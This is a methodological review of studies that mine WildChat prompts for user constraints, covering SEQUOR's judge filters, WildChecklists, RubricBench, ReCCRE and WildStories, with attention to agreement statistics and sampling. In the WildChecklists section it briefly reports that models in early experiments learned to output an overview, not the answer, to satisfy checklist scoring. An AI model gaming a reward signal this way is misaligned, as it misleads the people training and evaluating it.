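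The printed examples show why a check would help. One user asks for a list of 50 descriptions of a photo, each in English and more than 150 words long. GPT-4o omitted the language and the minimum length, and listed the description of the photo as a constraint. In another task, the user asks for a story about a man who wakes up as his wife, with the instruction to "focus only on the first hour after waking up". GPT-4o omitted that too, although it's a clearer case of focus than the shark attack.

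The summary of the ACL version does mention human checks. Experts rated the decompositions of two random sets of 100 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average scores were 4.71 for correctness, 4.64 for completeness and 4.77 for independence. But version 1 gave the same three scores for Llama 3.1 70B, so they probably describe the older decompositions. If so, they are little evidence of the quality of GPT-4o's. Averages also hide how errors are spread. A completeness score of 4.64 could mean that 36 lists in 100 scored 4 and the rest 5, or that nine scored 1 and the rest 5.

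The summary reports that the filter agreed with human judgment 75.8% of the time, but not which requests the humans read. If they read only requests that the filter had kept, 75.8% is its precision, and about 1,800 of the 7,523 tasks contain no constraint by human judgment. If they read a random sample of everything Llama scored, the filter could have reached 75.8% with no false positives, by correctly flagging 10% of the requests, correctly rejecting 65.8% and missing 24.2%. About 34% of requests would then contain a constraint.

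## SEQUOR: keeping only the constraints that judges agree on

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep following instructions over a long conversation. To build the test, the team searched the same log as Lior and colleagues, but read whole conversations instead of first messages. The test gives a model a constraint such as "Don't use any pronouns", asks it 50 everyday questions and has another model judge every answer. With a single constraint, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26 percentage points between the first question and the last.

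SEQUOR can pair any constraint with any question, so the team wanted constraints that don't depend on a topic. They filtered user-written constraints down to 1,446.

### Reading every turn

The team gave each English conversation to Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, and asked it to list the task and the constraints in every user message. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* counts 777,453 English conversations in the log, with 1,498,473 user messages. Nearly half of these messages are follow-ups, which RealInstruct and WildIFEval leave out.

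Detection and decomposition happen in one step. Qwen returns an empty list for a message without constraints, so the share of messages with a non-empty list would estimate how common constraints are. The paper doesn't report that share, and it describes no human check of the extraction.

The extraction prompt defines a constraint as a condition that limits how the model generates its output, "rather than what task it performs". Qwen has to put each constraint into one of four categories, which Qin, Song and colleagues had introduced in *InFoBench* (2024):

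- linguistic guidelines, such as using the passive voice throughout
- style rules, such as explaining something as if to a child
- format specifications, such as a numbered list
- number limitations, such as exactly two examples

InFoBench has a fifth category, content, for the topics or details that an answer should cover. Canaverde and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left it out because content constraints were harder to extract and less suited to reuse in many contexts. For example, "mention the stone in the Taipei museum" would make no sense attached to a question about gardening. The difficulty of extraction is more relevant to counting. The paper gives no error rates to support it, but it fits the trouble that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had with trip notes and essay outlines in the two earlier datasets.

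The exclusion is large. In WildIFEval, the two most common types of constraint, Include / Avoid and Focus / Emphasis, are both about content.

The worked example in the prompt shows how SEQUOR separates constraints from the task. A user says hello, then asks for a formal email of 300 words to a boss who schedules too many meetings. The user next asks for the email to include suggestions for managing meetings better, in a bullet-point list, and finally for a more polite tone. The example answer lists four constraints: the formal tone, the 300 words, the bullet points and the more polite tone. The suggestions are part of the task, even though the user introduces them with "make sure to include". In RealInstruct's classifier prompt, "make sure to" is a sign of a constraint. A study that kept only the first message, "Hello!", would have found no constraints.

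### Removing repeats

Before the main filters, the team removed constraints that contained offensive words or that a language detector didn't recognise as English with enough confidence. One of the offensive-word lists matches sequences of letters, even inside longer words, and includes "sex", so it would also have removed a request for an Essex accent.

The team also removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares texts by the short runs of words they share. Let $s$ be the number of three-word runs that two constraints have in common, divided by the number of different runs in the pair. With the paper's settings, the method matches them with probability

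$$1-(1-s^4)^{50}$$

which is already 96% when $s$ is 0.5. "Answer in the voice of a tired medieval monk" and the same sentence with "knight" share six of eight runs, so one of them would almost certainly be removed. But "All responses must be snarky" and "Make responses in a snarky manner" share none, and both are among the paper's examples from the finished pool. So the pool can contain the same demand twice and lack demands that differ in one important word.

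Removing repeats makes sense for a test, especially with this log, where Zheng and colleagues noticed groups of prompts built on the same template and suspected that users had submitted them with scripts. But removing repeats also removes the information on how often people ask for something. If 10,000 users had asked for a single paragraph in the same words, the pool would still contain that constraint once.

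### Three filters

Three open models, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7, acted as judges for the remaining filters. Each filter tried every constraint on 100 tasks.

| Filter | What the judges see | Condition for keeping the constraint | The paper's example of a constraint to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | The constraint and a task | Every judge finds that it applies to at least 70% of the tasks | "Your answer must include a Python function definition" |
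| Non-trivial | Answers by models that were not given the constraint | Every judge finds that at least 70% of the answers fail it | "Answer in proper English" |
| Non-subjective | Answers by models that were told to follow it | All three judges give the same verdict on at least 70% of the tasks | "Write a creative response" |

The first filter checks relevance. For example, a model could satisfy a constraint to add a Python function to a cake recipe, but the constraint has nothing to do with the recipe. The judges answer four yes/no questions about each pair, including whether the constraint belongs to one of the four categories. That question gives the team a second chance to catch content constraints that Qwen extracted by mistake.

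People often add a condition because it suits the task at hand, and this filter tends to remove such conditions. The user in RealInstruct wanted alliteration in headlines for a rental website. That demand was clear and a judge could check it, but it would make little sense in most other requests. The result also depends on which 100 tasks the team sampled, and the paper doesn't specify whether they came from the log or from the questions the team generated for the test. Zheng and colleagues found that coding and software were the most common subjects in the log, so a condition about Python would fit real prompts more often than it would fit questions about everyday life.

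The second filter is stricter than its name suggests, because it removes a constraint even when only 35% of the answers happen to meet it without the model being asked to. This is reasonable for a test, since a model would otherwise get credit for what it does by default. The filter also removes demands such as "make sure the answer is correct", which WildIFEval counts as constraints.

But "Answer in proper English" is still an explicit constraint. Whether it counts as trivial depends on the four small models that wrote the answers, which are all newer than the log. Users wrote the prompts in 2023, about half of them to Vicuna-13B, and some may have asked for proper English because the previous answer wasn't in it. The pool is therefore not a reliable record of what people want, since it leaves out their requests for correct grammar but includes "Include grammar mistakes", which passed all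 three filters.

### Agreement as an entry condition

RealInstruct chose its prompts first and then measured how well annotators agreed about the answers. SEQUOR uses agreement to choose which constraints to keep. It calls the constraints that pass "objectively verifiable", but this means only that three models tend to reach the same verdict on them. A constraint can pass even if no simple program could check it, such as a requirement that the answer be snarky.

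The third filter treats disagreement as a sign that a constraint is subjective, which it often is. Qin and colleagues had the same difficulty with an instruction to write a "helpful" questionnaire, because people don't agree on what "helpful" means. In response, they wrote a harder set of instructions and revised the wording until two experts were satisfied. They could do this because they were inventing the instructions, whereas Canaverde and colleagues could only keep or discard constraints that users had already written.

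Judges can also disagree because one of them makes a mistake. A limit of 300 words is perfectly objective, but a language model that estimates the length without counting may get it wrong. Suppose each judge is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three give the same verdict is

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3 = 1 - 3p(1-p)$$

This reaches 70% only when $p$ is about 0.89. If the judges were right 85% of the time, they would agree on about 62% of the answers, and SEQUOR would remove the word limit as subjective.

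The same formula shows how a vague constraint can pass the filter. Let $p$ now be the share of answers that each judge approves, and suppose the judges approve answers at random. At 90% approval, all three agree 73% of the time, which is enough to pass. High approval rates are plausible because the models that wrote the answers had been told to follow the constraint. Kappa would correct for this chance agreement, but the filter uses the raw percentage. That may be why the pool includes "Write in a creative and new way", even though the paper gives "Write a creative response" as its example of a subjective constraint. The pool also includes "Make the answer absurd and hilarious".

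Real judges make correlated mistakes, which raises their agreement further. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled the same 1,000 items in a different task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. The panel gave only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Three models that agree about a constraint may therefore have misread it in the same way.

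Canaverde and colleagues tested their judges' accuracy by taking 500 constraints from the pool and having two commercial models write answers intended to follow or break them. The four candidate judges classified 91.5% to 94.9% of the answers correctly. GPT-oss-120B, which the team chose for the main experiments, rejected 11.5% of the answers meant to comply and accepted 0.7% of those meant to violate the constraint. Some of the rejected answers may in fact have broken their constraints, since the team checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

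These accuracy figures probably don't apply to users' constraints in general. Three of the four candidates had also served as judges in the filters, so they were tested on constraints they had already agreed on.

### What the 1,446 constraints represent

The appendix plots how many constraints pass each filter at different thresholds, but 1,446 is the only exact count in the paper. That is about one constraint for every thousand English user messages in the log. WildIFEval has about 17 times as many distinct constraints, taken from 1/200 as many messages in the same log. The comparison is rough, because WildIFEval counts two constraints as distinct if their wording differs at all, but it shows that the size of either collection is a poor measure of how common constraints are.

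The email to the boss shows how the pipeline can discard most of a user's demands. Extraction drops the suggestions for better meetings because they are content. "Write in a more polite tone" refers to an earlier draft, so the judges might find that it doesn't apply to most other tasks. "Write in formal tone" might fail the second filter if the small models already write formally enough. Of the user's five or more demands, perhaps only the bullet points and the word limit would remain, and the word limit only if the judges can agree on the word count.

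The constraints that pass the filters are often unusual, because each has to suit almost any topic, describe something models seldom do unprompted, and leave the judges in little doubt. Answering in Azerbaijani meets all three conditions, as does replacing every "c" with a "b". The pool also includes an instruction to start each response with "[POLYTORIA]", along with some ordinary requests, such as "Write 2 paragraphs".

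This filtering is reasonable because SEQUOR was meant to test models fairly. Irrelevant constraints can't be scored sensibly, trivial ones give every model easy points, and subjective ones could make the ranking of models depend on the choice of judge. The paper never presents the pool as an estimate of how often users set constraints.

SEQUOR calls its constraints "realistic", which is only partly true. Each one is based on something a user wrote, but the test doesn't reflect how often users ask for each constraint. SEQUOR draws them from the pool at random, so the "[POLYTORIA]" prefix is as likely to come up as a limit of two paragraphs. Weighting each constraint by how often it appeared in the log would make the test more representative without adding back the subjective ones.

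Qwen's raw output would be more useful for a census than the finished pool. It covers follow-up messages and still includes everything that the three filters later removed. Someone would still have to estimate its precision and recall. Because it leaves out content constraints, the census would measure only the prevalence of constraints on language, style, format and number. A user who asked only for the suggestions about meetings would count as having set no constraint.

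## WildChecklists: turning 130,000 WildChat prompts into yes/no questions

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to list everything a good answer to a prompt needs, whether or not the user asked for it. SEQUOR, by contrast, filtered out constraints that were tied to a topic, met by default or hard to judge. Viswanathan's team used their lists to score pairs of answers and trained models to prefer the better one. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks they tried.

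WildChecklists contains checklists for 130,000 WildChat prompts, excluding conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. The prompts were not selected for having constraints, and they include requests about code. WildChecklists is therefore closer to everyday traffic than RealInstruct or WildIFEval. That would make it a better basis for estimating prevalence, except that many of its checklist items are not explicit constraints.

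### WildBench, the forerunner

In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already written a checklist for each of 1,024 tasks from WildChat. They first removed near-duplicates and very short or very long queries. To find difficult tasks, they had three models rate the difficulty of the rest and dropped those that all three rated easy. They then sampled 1,500 tasks, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones.

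Each checklist has five to ten questions, which the team compiled from the output of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and reviewed by hand. A judge model uses the checklist as a guide when it scores an answer from 1 to 10. Using the checklists slightly raised the correlation between these scores and human votes in Chatbot Arena, from 0.905 to 0.925.

One user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on the impact of the G20 summit, with poetic language, plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues print six of the questions for this task. Five restate parts of the request, but the sixth asks whether the essay has a clear and logical structure, which the user never mentioned. Only three of the five contain a phrase such as "as requested by the user", so a search for such phrases would miss some stated requirements. The reviewers checked that the questions were clear,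 interpretable and relevant, but a question about structure can meet all three criteria without coming from the user.

The minimum of five questions also makes a list's length a poor guide to the number of constraints. A difficult task with a single constraint still gets at least four other questions.

### What an item has to do

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that an answer is acceptable if and only if every question gets a "yes". This requires the list to be comprehensive, covering most relevant aspects of quality, and each item to be natural, following from the prompt. They also wanted each item to be objective, so that a judge or program can check it, and atomic, so that it covers only one aspect.

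"Natural" is a looser condition than "explicit" because an item can follow from a prompt without being stated in it. If the user leaves something important unstated, a comprehensive checklist must include an item for it.

The definition also fits badly with the 0-to-100 importance weights the team gave the items. If an answer has to pass every item to be acceptable, no item should matter less than another. But the score is a weighted average, so an answer that fails a low-weight item loses only a few points.

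### Two ways to write a checklist

In the direct method, which comes from the 2024 system TICK, a model reads the prompt and lists its requirements. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who created TICK, still use checklists written for each prompt in *Check Your Work* and add a new way of weighting the items. Viswanathan and colleagues worried that a direct list would mostly repeat the prompt.

In their alternative, the candidate-based method, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the prompt. The smaller ones tend to make more mistakes, so the answers vary in quality. Then a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the answers, writes a checklist of all the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight.

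One prompt in the paper asks how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. A direct list might contain a single question about whether the answer explains this effect, or separate questions about dyspraxia and incident command. The paper's list has five items. The failures in the last column are invented examples of how weak answers could lead to such a list.

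| Item in the paper's checklist | Weight | A failure that could suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how dyspraxia affects incident command | 100 | The answer only defines dyspraxia |
| Has a logical flow | 90 | It jumps between symptoms and advice |
| Covers several effects | 80 | It stops after slow handwriting |
| Has no irrelevant information | 75 | It recounts the history of fire brigades |
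| Is concise | 75 | It makes the same point three times |

The direct list stays close to the words of the prompt, while the candidate-based list also depends on which mistakes the small models made. With better small models, the same prompt might have produced a shorter list.

The large model may also have seen a reference answer, which would be another source of items that the user never mentioned. Viswanathan and colleagues say in a footnote that they used no "ground truth" or output from other models to generate checklists for one of their tests, unlike on WildChat. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements such methods, includes versions of the candidate-based method with and without a reference answer.

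### The comparison on InFoBench

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on InFoBench. GPT-4o rated the lists for all 500 instructions, with no indication of which method had produced each list. The team hand-rated the lists for the first 50 instructions in the benchmark's "easy" set.

| Rater (instructions) | Method | Natural | Objective | Comprehensive | Atomic | Preferred overall |
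|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (50) | Direct | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0% |
| Manual (50) | Candidate-based | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o (500) | Direct | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o (500) | Candidate-based | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2% |

In both the manual and GPT-4o ratings, the direct method scored higher on naturalness, and the candidate-based method scored higher on objectiveness, atomicity and overall preference. The candidate-based method's lead in atomicity was 22 points in the manual ratings but only 0.4 in GPT-4o's.

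Human raters found the candidate-based lists more comprehensive than the direct lists, by 8 points, but GPT-4o found them less comprehensive, by 4.4 points. The paper nevertheless describes the direction of the differences as consistent. The disagreement matters because the candidate-based method is supposed to find requirements that a direct list misses. It may have arisen because the two evaluations cover different instructions.

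The manual preference, 28 instructions against 19 with three undecided, is also weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. GPT-4o's preference, 256 against 203, is much less likely to be due to chance, but it relies on one model's judgments.

Zhou and Tan's results point slightly the other way. They took 100 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and checked how often a checklist gave that answer the higher score. The direct lists did so for 75 pairs and the candidate-based lists, without reference answers, for 70. That difference is too small to rank the methods, but it doesn't suggest that candidate-based lists are better for comparing answers.

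None of this measures how well either method finds explicit constraints. A list could score well on all four qualities and still consist mostly of things the user never mentioned.

### Stated and inferred requirements

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for checklists, distinguishes explicit requirements from implicit ones, which the reader has to infer. If a user asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents, the need to avoid jargon is implicit. A request for a walking tour for the elderly implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

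WildChecklists mixes explicit and inferred constraints with a third kind of item, the task itself. The dyspraxia prompt has five checklist items but no explicit constraints, because the first item is the task and the other four are inferred. In another prompt from the paper, the user asks for a sentence with the word "dense". One item checks for that word, which is an explicit constraint. The other checks for a coherent and grammatically correct sentence, which is hardly atomic because it combines part of the task with two inferred conditions.

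The team also added one universal requirement to every list, with a weight of 100. The requirement is that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a tone that suits the context. They added it because some models in early experiments had learned to produce an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The requirement is easy to subtract from a count of items because its wording never changes, but it can overlap with other items. In the dyspraxia list, for example, the requirements to be concise and to leave out irrelevant information both repeat part of it.

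Even after this subtraction, the number of items is a poor measure of the number of constraints. One user typed only "List of Shonen jump series", referring to a Japanese comics magazine, and the checklist for that prompt has five items. Another user asked for a unique, easy-to-understand article on spiderweb tattoos with 2,500 words, headings, a list, less passive voice, no conclusion and no sentence over 20 words. That prompt has eight explicit constraints, but its checklist has only six items, including the universal requirement, so at least three constraints must be missing or share an item with another.

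In a third case, the checklist omits a constraint. A user who wanted an animation with chaotic movement added "leave no comments in code". The checklist covers the movement, the frames, the pauses and the universal requirement, but not the comments, although the demand is explicit and a program could check it. Zhang and colleagues' distinction between stated and inferred items can't restore a constraint that the model left out.

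### Weights and verifier programs

Inferred items often have lower importance weights, but a cut-off of 100 would only partly separate them from explicit constraints. In the dyspraxia list, it would remove all four inferred items but keep the task, which isn't a constraint either. For a prompt that asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, it would keep the inferred item "accurate and complete", which has a weight of 100. For the tattoo article, it would remove four items with weights of 80 to 95 and keep only the word count and the universal requirement, leaving the word count as the user's only constraint.

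The verifier programs could help to find verifiable constraints. For each item, a model decides whether a short Python program can check it exactly, and writes the program if so. The instructions allow code only for syntax or format, and advise the model to leave the item to a "human expert" 95% of the time. In one worked example, the item asks whether a history course includes two mid-term exams and a final, and the model should decline because a text can describe exams in many ways. Because the instructions are so cautious, counting the items with programs would probably underestimate the number of verifiable items.

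The existence of a checking program doesn't show that the user stated the condition either. In another worked example, the prompt is for a brand story for an Islamic shop, and the item asks whether the answer contains any Arabic. A program can check this by looking for Arabic characters, but the printed prompt contains no request for them. The programs also aren't always exact. For the Spanish translation, the program-based score was 100 for both a correct answer and a jumble of several languages, while the judge model gave the jumble 0.

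The NeurIPS version of the paper announces the release of the dataset, models and code. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, *wildchecklists en shuffled*, contains each prompt, a preferred and a rejected answer, their scores, and the checklist with its weights, so readers can filter items by weight. The copy has no column for the programs, so anyone working from it would have to regenerate them with the instructions printed in the paper.

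No published study seems to use the weights or the programs to count explicit constraints. Anyone who tried would have to check whether the user stated each checklist item in the prompt, and also read the prompt for constraints the checklist lacks, so the checklist would save little work.

### Generated checklists against human ones

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely generated checklists match those of human experts. For each of 1,147 prompts, two annotators independently wrote yes/no items from the prompt alone. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the items the annotators agreed on. Most of the final lists have four to six items.

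The five automatic methods they compared recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human lists. TICK, the direct method, had the lowest recall, at 26.3%, and 74.1% of its items had no match. The comparison did not include Viswanathan and colleagues' candidate-based method.

These figures probably make the generated lists look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched items hallucinations, but an item can be correct and still be absent from the human list, because the reviewer removed anything that seemed inessential. The recall figures also combine explicit and implicit requirements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models handle explicit instructions well and miss implicit ones. If so, recall for explicit constraints alone is higher than the combined 26% to 54%, but they don't report it separately.

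The differences affect judgments. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven judge models the human lists instead of generated ones, the judges picked the better of two answers 22 to 28 percentage points more often. *RubricRAG* (2026), which compares generated and human lists for health questions and research tasks, similarly finds that models may capture the general intent but miss the detailed criteria that experts include.

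Even a better checklist may not be a better record of what the user said. One prompt in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written checklist requires the model to notice that the interest rate is missing, avoid guessing it, and ask the user for it. All three items are sensible, but none is an explicit constraint, so a model that reproduced the checklist perfectly would add three to the count for a prompt that contains none.

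Prompts with known constraints would allow a cleaner test, because we could count how many of the stated constraints a generator finds and how many items it adds. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) generates checklists for IFEval-style prompts, which are of this kind, and finds that the quality of the checklists affects how well a model learns from them. However, constraints written for a benchmark may be easier to spot than those in a hurried message to a chatbot.

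## ReCCRE and WildStories: labelling the parts of a WildChat prompt

Many items in WildChecklists describe things the user never wrote. Two other studies also use WildChat but label only what is in the prompt. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studies how people phrase their requests to chatbots, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studies how people revise their prompts for stories. Neither team was looking for constraints or gave them a separate category, so the labels show which other categories constraints end up in.

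### Four labels for every word

Zhu and colleagues wanted to separate how people ask from what they ask for. They named their dataset ReCCRE after its four labels: request content, context, roles and expressions. Every word of a prompt gets exactly one label.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the user wants the model to do or achieve | "2 page summary" |
| Context | Details or pasted text that support a request | A pasted research paper |
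| Role | A part the model should play | "a multilingual expert" |
| Expression | The remaining wording | "So I'd like you to" |

In one of the paper's examples, a user types "2 page summary", pastes in a paper on climate change and adds "no extra words just show the paragraphs". Most readers would find two constraints here, the length and the ban on extra words. Zhu and colleagues label both phrases as "request".

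Neither constraint can be found from the labels alone. The ban on extra words has its own span, but that span has the same label as a task. The length shares a span with "summary", so someone looking for constraints would have to split that span first.

This labelling suits the study's purpose. A request can be a goal as well as a task, and a user who wants only the paragraphs has that as a goal. The team then mainly analysed the leftover expressions, so the kinds of request mattered little to them.

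It matters more in an example from the follow-up study, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026). One user had seven conversations with the chatbot. In the last three, the user asked about customer service, then for a story, then for an explanation of an article, each time demanding simple words only and a limit of 60 or 100 words. Zhu and colleagues label this demand as a second, "auxiliary" request. Yet the user carried it from task to task, which the expression label is supposed to capture. It is also the kind of reusable constraint that SEQUOR looked for.

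A second request doesn't always count as a constraint, though. In an earlier conversation, the same user asked for a Java class and then for extra functionality, which just added to the task.

One of the paper's patterns is "Please be sure to" followed by a request. The phrase may signal a constraint, like "make sure to" in RealInstruct's classifier prompt, but it is labelled as an expression and the condition as a request. Searching the expressions for such phrases would find some constraints, but would miss both of those in the climate prompt.

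Other constraints are probably labelled as context. The patterns include a request followed by "where" and some context, so a condition such as "where the hero never speaks" could get the same label as a pasted article.

Roles, which WildIFEval counts as constraints, are the exception because they have their own label. The role label also covers the voice of a text, such as "write as a college student" in a request for an email. According to the follow-up study, fewer than 10% of the conversations include a role. This is the closest thing in ReCCRE to a prevalence figure for any kind of constraint.

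### One annotator and two models

One of the authors labelled a small random batch of prompts by hand. The team gave the labelling rules to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, and fine-tuned both on this batch. They then repeated the following steps three times:

1. Both models label a new random batch.
2. If their labels for a prompt are close enough, the team accepts GPT-4o's version.
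3. If not, the human annotator chooses between the two versions, or relabels the prompt if both are wrong.
4. The team adds the batch to the training data and fine-tunes both models again.

The three rounds covered 762 prompts. The models agreed on 57% of the prompts in the first round, 79% in the second and 87% in the third. Qwen, which was cheaper to run, then labelled the full dataset alone.

The rise from 57% to 87% is weak evidence that the labels were right, because both models learned from the same data, which included GPT-4o's labels for prompts the annotator had not reviewed. If both models made the same mistake in the first round, that mistake went into the training data for the second round.

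The annotator had to review only the disagreements, about 196 of the 762 prompts (roughly a quarter) if the three batches were equally large. With only one annotator, the paper can't report agreement between humans. It also doesn't report precision or recall against human labels.

The paper also doesn't specify how close the labels had to be to count as agreeing, which matters for constraints because they are often short. Suppose a user pastes in a 2,000-word article and adds "no extra words just show the paragraphs". If one model labels those seven words as context and the other as request, they still agree on more than 99% of the words. Depending on the threshold, the prompt could count as an agreement, and nobody would review the seven words on which the models differed.

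### Which first messages remain

ReCCRE started with 317,373 first messages, mostly in English, and kept 211,414, about two thirds. Zhu and colleagues removed messages that contain no request, such as a factual question about the third US president. They also used a spam filter to remove conversations that were too similar to the previous one or followed it too quickly. Two thirds is therefore not an estimate of the share of messages that contain a request, because the paper doesn't report how many messages each filter removed.

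Factual questions probably have fewer constraints than requests for a text, so removing them should raise the share of prompts with constraints. The spam filter could raise or lower the share, depending on what people were repeating.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the first and twentieth requests of long-term users. By the twentieth, users wrote fewer prompts that only stack one request on another, and more that combine a request with context. A stacked request can be either an extra task or a constraint, so the change could mean that experienced users set fewer constraints, ask for fewer things at once, or both.

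The messages date from April 2023 to May 2024, and prompting habits have changed since. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Users in 2025 were 14.9 percentage points less likely to spell out the action they wanted, the largest change in the study. If a user pastes in an article and writes only "100 words, simple", only the length and the style could count as the request. A labeller using RealInstruct's three-way split would have to supply the task that the user left out.

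### Finding the story prompts

Deshmukh and colleagues started with the full version of WildChat-4.8M and kept its 3,859,684 English prompts. Dropping those with fewer than 20 words left 2,560,447. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, classified 275,635 of these (10.8%) as requests for a story. These prompts make up WildStories.

The minimum length removed a third of the English prompts. "Write a 100-word story about a dragon who hates fire" would be too short, even though it has an obvious constraint, and so would most follow-ups like "make it funnier". The remaining story prompts have a median length of 114 words, which leaves plenty of room for constraints.

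The instructions for Qwen define a story as a narrative with invented characters, events, dialogue or scenes. They exclude roleplay that is not itself a story, so WildStories is a poor source for estimating the share of users who want roleplay. Roleplay is still one of the four formats that the team later assigned to the prompts it found, along with prose, script and voiceover narration.

The 10.8% also depends heavily on which conversations are in the log. Among prompts that WildChat doesn't label toxic, the share is 5.2% (88,451 of 1,697,403). Repeating the search on the standard version of the log, which leaves out toxic conversations, would probably give about half the published figure.

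A few prolific users also have a large effect. WildStories covers 14,404 internet addresses, with a median of two prompts each but a mean of 19. An earlier study, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), used a broader definition of fiction that includes roleplay and "what if" questions. It found fiction in 34% of the English conversations in the first WildChat release, but in 7.1% after limiting the sample to one conversation per user.

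Some of this comes from people who repeatedly submit the same story idea with small changes. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped such prompts and matched each one to the earlier prompt it most resembled. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. A study that keeps the first message of every conversation could therefore count the same constraints many times, once for each version of a prompt.

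### Six components

The team next had Gemma 4 31B, another open model, mark which of six components each story prompt contains; a prompt can have several. The paper describes instructions and premises as common and examples as rare, but doesn't report what share of prompts contain each component. The table it cites counts edits (single changes from one version of a prompt to the next) by the components in the earlier version. The last column below gives those counts as shares of all 165,846 edits.

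| Component | What it covers | Share of edits made to prompts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Directions to the model, such as tone, length, genre or format | 82.6% |
| Premise | A brief description of the characters, setting or situation | 78.4% |
| Story summary | Two or more plot events in order | 44.7% |
| Story stub | An opening for the model to continue | 26.7% |
| Jailbreak | Attempts to override the model's restrictions | 7.0% |
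| Example | A sample text that shows the desired style or format | 2.6% |

The 82.6% gives more weight to prompts that users revised, so it isn't the share of all story prompts with instructions. A prompt that a user revised ten times counts at least ten times, and the more than 68,000 story prompts with no near-duplicate aren't counted in the table. People who revise a prompt repeatedly may also give more instructions than people who accept the first story. The shares among all story prompts would be easy to calculate from the labels, which the team is releasing with IDs that link them to WildChat.

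Only the instructions component matches what people ordinarily mean by a constraint, and its definition uses that word. But the definition covers "any direct instructions to the model", which, read literally, includes "write a story". Whether genre counts as a constraint is also debatable, since a user who asks for a horror story may just be naming the task.

Jailbreaks state conditions as well, but mostly about what the model may refuse.

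The premise and the summary contain what other studies call content constraints. For example, the shark attack, the year and the place in WildIFEval's Florida story would be part of the premise here. A stub is context rather than an explicit constraint. The model can infer something about the desired style from an example, but the user doesn't state that style in words, so an example is not an explicit constraint either.

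Suppose a user requests a funny story about a knight who is afraid of horses, in under 300 words and with no dialogue. Gemma should mark instructions and premise. The single mark for instructions covers the humour, the word limit and the ban on dialogue. With these labels, a researcher could estimate how many story prompts have constraints, but not how many constraints each prompt has.

### Constraints that users add later

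Deshmukh and colleagues also had Gemma classify what each edit changed. About 40% of the edits concern the plot. Another 10.6% concern instructions to the model, which include roles, limits on behaviour and the format of the answer. The words most typical of these instruction edits include "sentences", "paragraph" and "length", and they vary little between users.

Users added such instructions 8,898 times and removed them 2,686 times, so prompts tend to gain constraints as people revise them. A study that removes near-duplicates would therefore find a higher average number of constraints if it keeps the last version of each prompt than if it keeps the first. Changes of tone and genre fall into a separate category, with 2,175 additions and 911 removals.

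### How the team checked the labels

For each step, two authors labelled 100 prompts without seeing the model's answers, and a third person broke ties. The team then compared the model's answers with the majority labels.

| Step | Krippendorff's alpha | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story request or not | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Story format | 0.721 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Prompt components | 0.809 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
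| Explicit content | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The annotators agreed more about components than about format, but their level of agreement is hard to interpret without comparing it with other studies. The precision of story detection suggests that about a fifth of the flagged prompts are not story requests, so the 10.8% figure needs correcting.

How well these figures apply to the whole dataset depends on how the team chose the 100 prompts. For format, components and explicit content, they took at most one prompt per IP address. For story detection, the team reports only that they sampled "by hashed IP" (a scrambled version of the address), which presumably also means at most one prompt per address.

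Sampling one prompt per address prevents a prolific user from filling the sample, but the results then describe a typical address rather than a typical prompt. If Gemma misreads a long template that one person submitted a thousand times, the error affects a thousand labels in WildStories but at most one prompt in the sample. Gupta and colleagues checked 300 conversations drawn at random, so prolific users counted in proportion to how many conversations they had. Some people may also appear in the address-based sample more than once, because Deshmukh and colleagues found signs that some used several addresses.

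The paper also doesn't mention whether the sample for story detection was split evenly between flagged and rejected prompts. In a simple random sample, only about 11 of the 100 prompts would be flagged, and both precision and recall would depend on a few cases. In a balanced sample, precision would be more reliable, but recall would look too high, because rejected prompts make up a much larger share of the log than of the sample. A precision of 0.78 fits either design, since it could be 7 out of 9 or 39 out of 50. The paper specifies an even split for a different check, which weakly suggests that this sample was not evenly split.

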